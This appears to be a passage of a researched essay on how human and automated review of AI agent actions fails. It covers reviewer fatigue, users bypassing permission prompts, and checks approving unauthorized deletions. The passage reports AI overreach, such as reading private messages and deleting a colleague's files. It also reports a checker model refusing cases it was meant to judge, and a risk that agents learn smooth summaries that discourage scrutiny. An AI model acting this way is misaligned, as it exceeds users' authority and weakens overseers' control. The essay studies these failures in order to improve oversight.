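If a review takes ten minutes, 1,080 reviews take 180 hours, which is a full working day for 22 or 23 people. A team of 20, each handling 48 refunds a day, would fall behind by 120 refunds a day. After ten working days the backlog would be 1,200, and a new refund would wait more than a day. The delay would affect customers whose refunds had no problem as well as the 8% whose cases needed a human.

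A queue like this may also make reviewers less attentive. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when a target appeared in 50% of searches, and 30% when it appeared in only 1%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, and the effect has proved hard to reduce. This matters in their work because well under 1% of cancer screens and baggage checks contain a target, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Reading a refund file is a different task from visual search, but if the effect carries over, cutting false alarms would reduce the number of reviews and also make the remaining ones more reliable.

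Escalating too much also leaves gaps in the rules unfixed. If humans decide each shipping dispute separately, different reviewers may answer the same question differently. A reviewer with 47 other cases to finish that day has little time to notice the pattern and tell the rule's author.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when reviewers get worse as their workload grows. An automated check scores the risk of each action that a coding agent proposes. Actions below a threshold run without review, and the rest go to a person. The probability that this person recognises a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of actions reviewed so far:

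r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 50, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 50 actions. The probability of catching a dangerous action then falls by two percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20% at the 90th and stays there.

Escalating more cases can be less safe. Suppose ten refunds in a day are violations and a reviewer has a capacity of 50. If the company escalates the 50 most suspicious refunds, which include nine of the violations, the reviewer catches all nine and one gets through. If the company escalates another 100 refunds to catch the tenth, the reviewer's average reliability over all 150 drops to 57%. Assuming the violations are spread evenly through the queue, the reviewer catches between five and six, and more than four get through.

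Turan ran the model on 125 actions, using risk scores from fixed rules and a language model.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a reviewer who never tires, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total loss, because the check was poor at recognising dangerous actions and Turan weighted the worst misses 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. Fatigue makes a lower escalation rate safer.

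This result comes from a simulation, and Turan acknowledges that it follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The curve optimistically assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, and pessimistically that the reviewer never recovers, even after a break. Most companies also can't use the escalation rates in the table as a guide, because Turan chose difficult actions and judged that 83 of the 125 needed approval or should never run. Where only 1% of cases need a human, the safest escalation rate would presumably be far lower.

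The result also depends on the order of the reviews. If the reviewer in the refund example started with the 50 most suspicious cases, reviewing the other 100 could do no harm, because the reviewer would tire only after catching the first nine violations. A company can sort its queue this way if refunds can wait until the afternoon, but not if an agent stops and waits for approval before each step.

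### How carefully do people review?

The largest experiment on this comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the coding agent Claude Code. It published the study to explain why its automated check would replace most of the agent's requests for the user's permission. Users had been approving 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

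For the experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no harm. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, so we can calculate how often both or neither did.

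| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have interrupted people throughout.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that reviewers tire, although even the fresh testers missed most dangerous commands, while Turan's reviewers start out perfect. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the moment of the dangerous request at random, so differences between the people in short and long sessions could explain part of the drop. The testers also had no code or data of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than users at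 work. Because the comparison covers only dangerous commands, a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The 89% is therefore hard to interpret without the rate at which the check blocks harmless commands, which Anthropic doesn't give for this experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Frequent requests can also lead people to turn the reviews off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A company that escalates too much may therefore have less oversight than it set up.

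Developers describe similar habits in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permission requests, 47.7% reported reading them carefully, 33.6% had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved by default. But 76.6% were more attentive to requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, so people seem to ration their attention rather than simply run out of it.

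### Fewer requests, but not more careful answers

Fatigue does not appear to be the whole problem. In a short study of 113 people from outside the software industry, Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people who received fewer requests answered them worse. Each person supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond the assigned task, for example reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

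One group of participants approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The third group first set its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decides | Average requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Requests to overreach that people approved |
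|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model, then the person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The rules reduced the number of requests, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions, including the important ones, still came back to them later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

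The approval rates don't show that writing rules made people less careful, because this group saw only the actions they had marked "ask". Some approvals may also have been sensible. Everyone in the group who was asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. The task hadn't asked for this call, but many travellers would welcome it. 18 requests in about 11 minutes may also be too few to tire anyone, so Yan's results don't contradict a decline after 50 requests.

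They do show that sending the right cases to a person isn't enough. In the second group, the model referred every overreaching action to participants, who still approved nearly half. A refund reviewer who sees "€140 refund, customer satisfied" may likewise approve it without noticing that a manager hasn't. Yan also warns that "ask" looks like a cautious compromise but only postpones the decision. For private data, "never" would have blocked every overreaching action without affecting the task, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". A company that sends every shipping dispute to a human has in effect chosen "ask".

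### What does it cost to escalate too little?

A company could shorten the queue by making its escalation flag stricter. Suppose the stricter flag catches only 60 of the 100 refunds that need a human but wrongly flags just 1% of the rest, or 99. Human reviewers would then receive 159 cases a day instead of 1,080.

| | Loose flag | Strict flag |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to reviewers | 1,080 | 159 |
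| Cost of reviews | €5,400 | €795 |
| Errors left if reviewers correct every one they see | 10 | 40 |
| Errors left if they correct 60% in the long queue and 95% in the short one | 46 | 43 |

With perfect reviewers, the strict flag saves €4,605 a day in reviews but lets 30 more errors through. It is cheaper if an error costs less than about €154. If an error costs €1,000, for example because a wrongly refused customer sues, the strict flag costs over €25,000 a day more. With tired reviewers, the strict flag leaves fewer errors and is cheaper whatever an error costs. The company must therefore measure how well its reviewers perform at each workload to tell which flag is better. The result can easily go the other way, as in the moderation study discussed earlier, where a simple threshold cost more than never escalating.

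Automated checks can also miss much more than you would expect from Anthropic's 89%. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the checks in three coding agents on routine tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete outdated files from a range of experiments. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that limit. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check approved it. Across all such tasks, the three checks approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority.

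Anthropic used commands that were obviously dangerous, while these actions were wrong only because they broke an unwritten limit. Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence stating the missing limits to each request and reran the checks on the same actions.

| Check | Unauthorized actions approved, before and after | Authorized actions blocked, before and after |
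|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an unauthorized action in 384 runs, so there was nothing to escalate. Adding the missing rule reduced both kinds of error, whereas changing a threshold usually reduces one and increases the other. This is the best available evidence on what a company loses by settling unclear cases one at a time.

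Using a stronger model as the checker was a poor substitute. Misses didn't fall for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to judge the cases it was meant to examine closely, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The gains from stating the limits are probably close to a best case, because Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the benchmark's own answers. A real user has to think of the limits first, perhaps prompted by a panel's disagreements.

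### Fewer readings in breast screening

The studies of permission requests used simulated tasks with nothing at stake, but breast screening has been studied with professionals working on real cases. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one supported by AI. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious findings.

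| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the AI-supported procedure was not meaningfully worse on that measure, and it showed this. An earlier analysis, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises, found that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and detected 29% more cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the gain in detection was not yet statistically significant after the first 80,033 women.

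The trial shows that less human review can go together with better results, even where only about one case in 200 is positive. At least one radiologist still read every examination, so the trial doesn't show that human review is dispensable. It also doesn't show that the lighter workload made radiologists more accurate, since the AI's help with detection could explain the whole improvement. For refunds, the closest equivalent would be a system that gives every disputed case to one person, adds a second person for the riskiest ones, and shows reviewers the line in the file that matters.

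### Designing reviews around the reviewer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the number of escalations is only part of the problem. Reviewing an AI system takes attention, judgement and knowledge of the work, and people lose all three when the system does most of the work for them. They summarize this as "Oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to Bainbridge (1983), who wrote that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

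They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train a system on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the system learns to write smooth summaries that discourage a closer look. A company that used its reviewers' verdicts to recalibrate a refund panel would run the same risk.

Their remedy is to treat the reviewer's needs as a design requirement on a par with the agent's abilities. Several of their proposals would work for disputed refunds:

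- **Decide first.** The reviewer records a verdict before seeing how the panel voted, so the vote can't sway it.
- **Group related cases.** One person reviews all the shipping disputes together, which also makes a gap in the rule easier to spot.
- **Plant test cases.** The company mixes known violations into the queue. A reviewer who misses them gets a break or further training.
- **Limit and rotate the work.** Reviewers take enforced breaks and regularly handle some refunds without AI.
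- **Change the incentives.** Nobody has to meet a target for cases closed, and nobody reviews a refund whose approval benefits them.

Planted cases would also supply the catch rate missing from the calculation at the start of this section. If reviewers catch only 10 of 20 planted violations, the company is probably below the 60% needed to make 1,080 daily reviews worthwhile. The amount reviewers click or write would be a less informative measure of attention. In the interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), one participant described how even a long interaction with an AI system could be mindless.

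Mitchell and colleagues argue that adapting to agents differs from adapting to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in a plan already under way. They also argue that better explanations won't solve the problem, because explanations help only people who still have the attention to read them, and can make a wrong answer more convincing. They doubt that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary, since nobody has yet demonstrated such reliability and current regulations require oversight anyway.

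Their position paper doesn't test the proposals together. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. The extra steps also take time, so a company that adopts them without reducing false alarms will have an even longer queue.

A small experiment illustrates this trade-off. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied actions that an agent proposed, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attached file contained raw invoice data from an earlier step. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

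| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more of the evidence. The further gain from organising it could be due to chance, and the study was exploratory. The better reviews also took about twice as long as the quick ones.

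If these rates held for the 1,080 flagged refunds, reviewers with the short description would need 4.9 hours and catch about 41 of the 90 errors. In the same time, reviewers with the best screen could handle only 530 refunds, and would catch about 33 errors if the company picked those refunds at random. They would catch more than reviewers with the short description only if the 530 refunds included at least 54 of the 90 errors, so the company would also need to tell which half of the queue is more likely to need a human.
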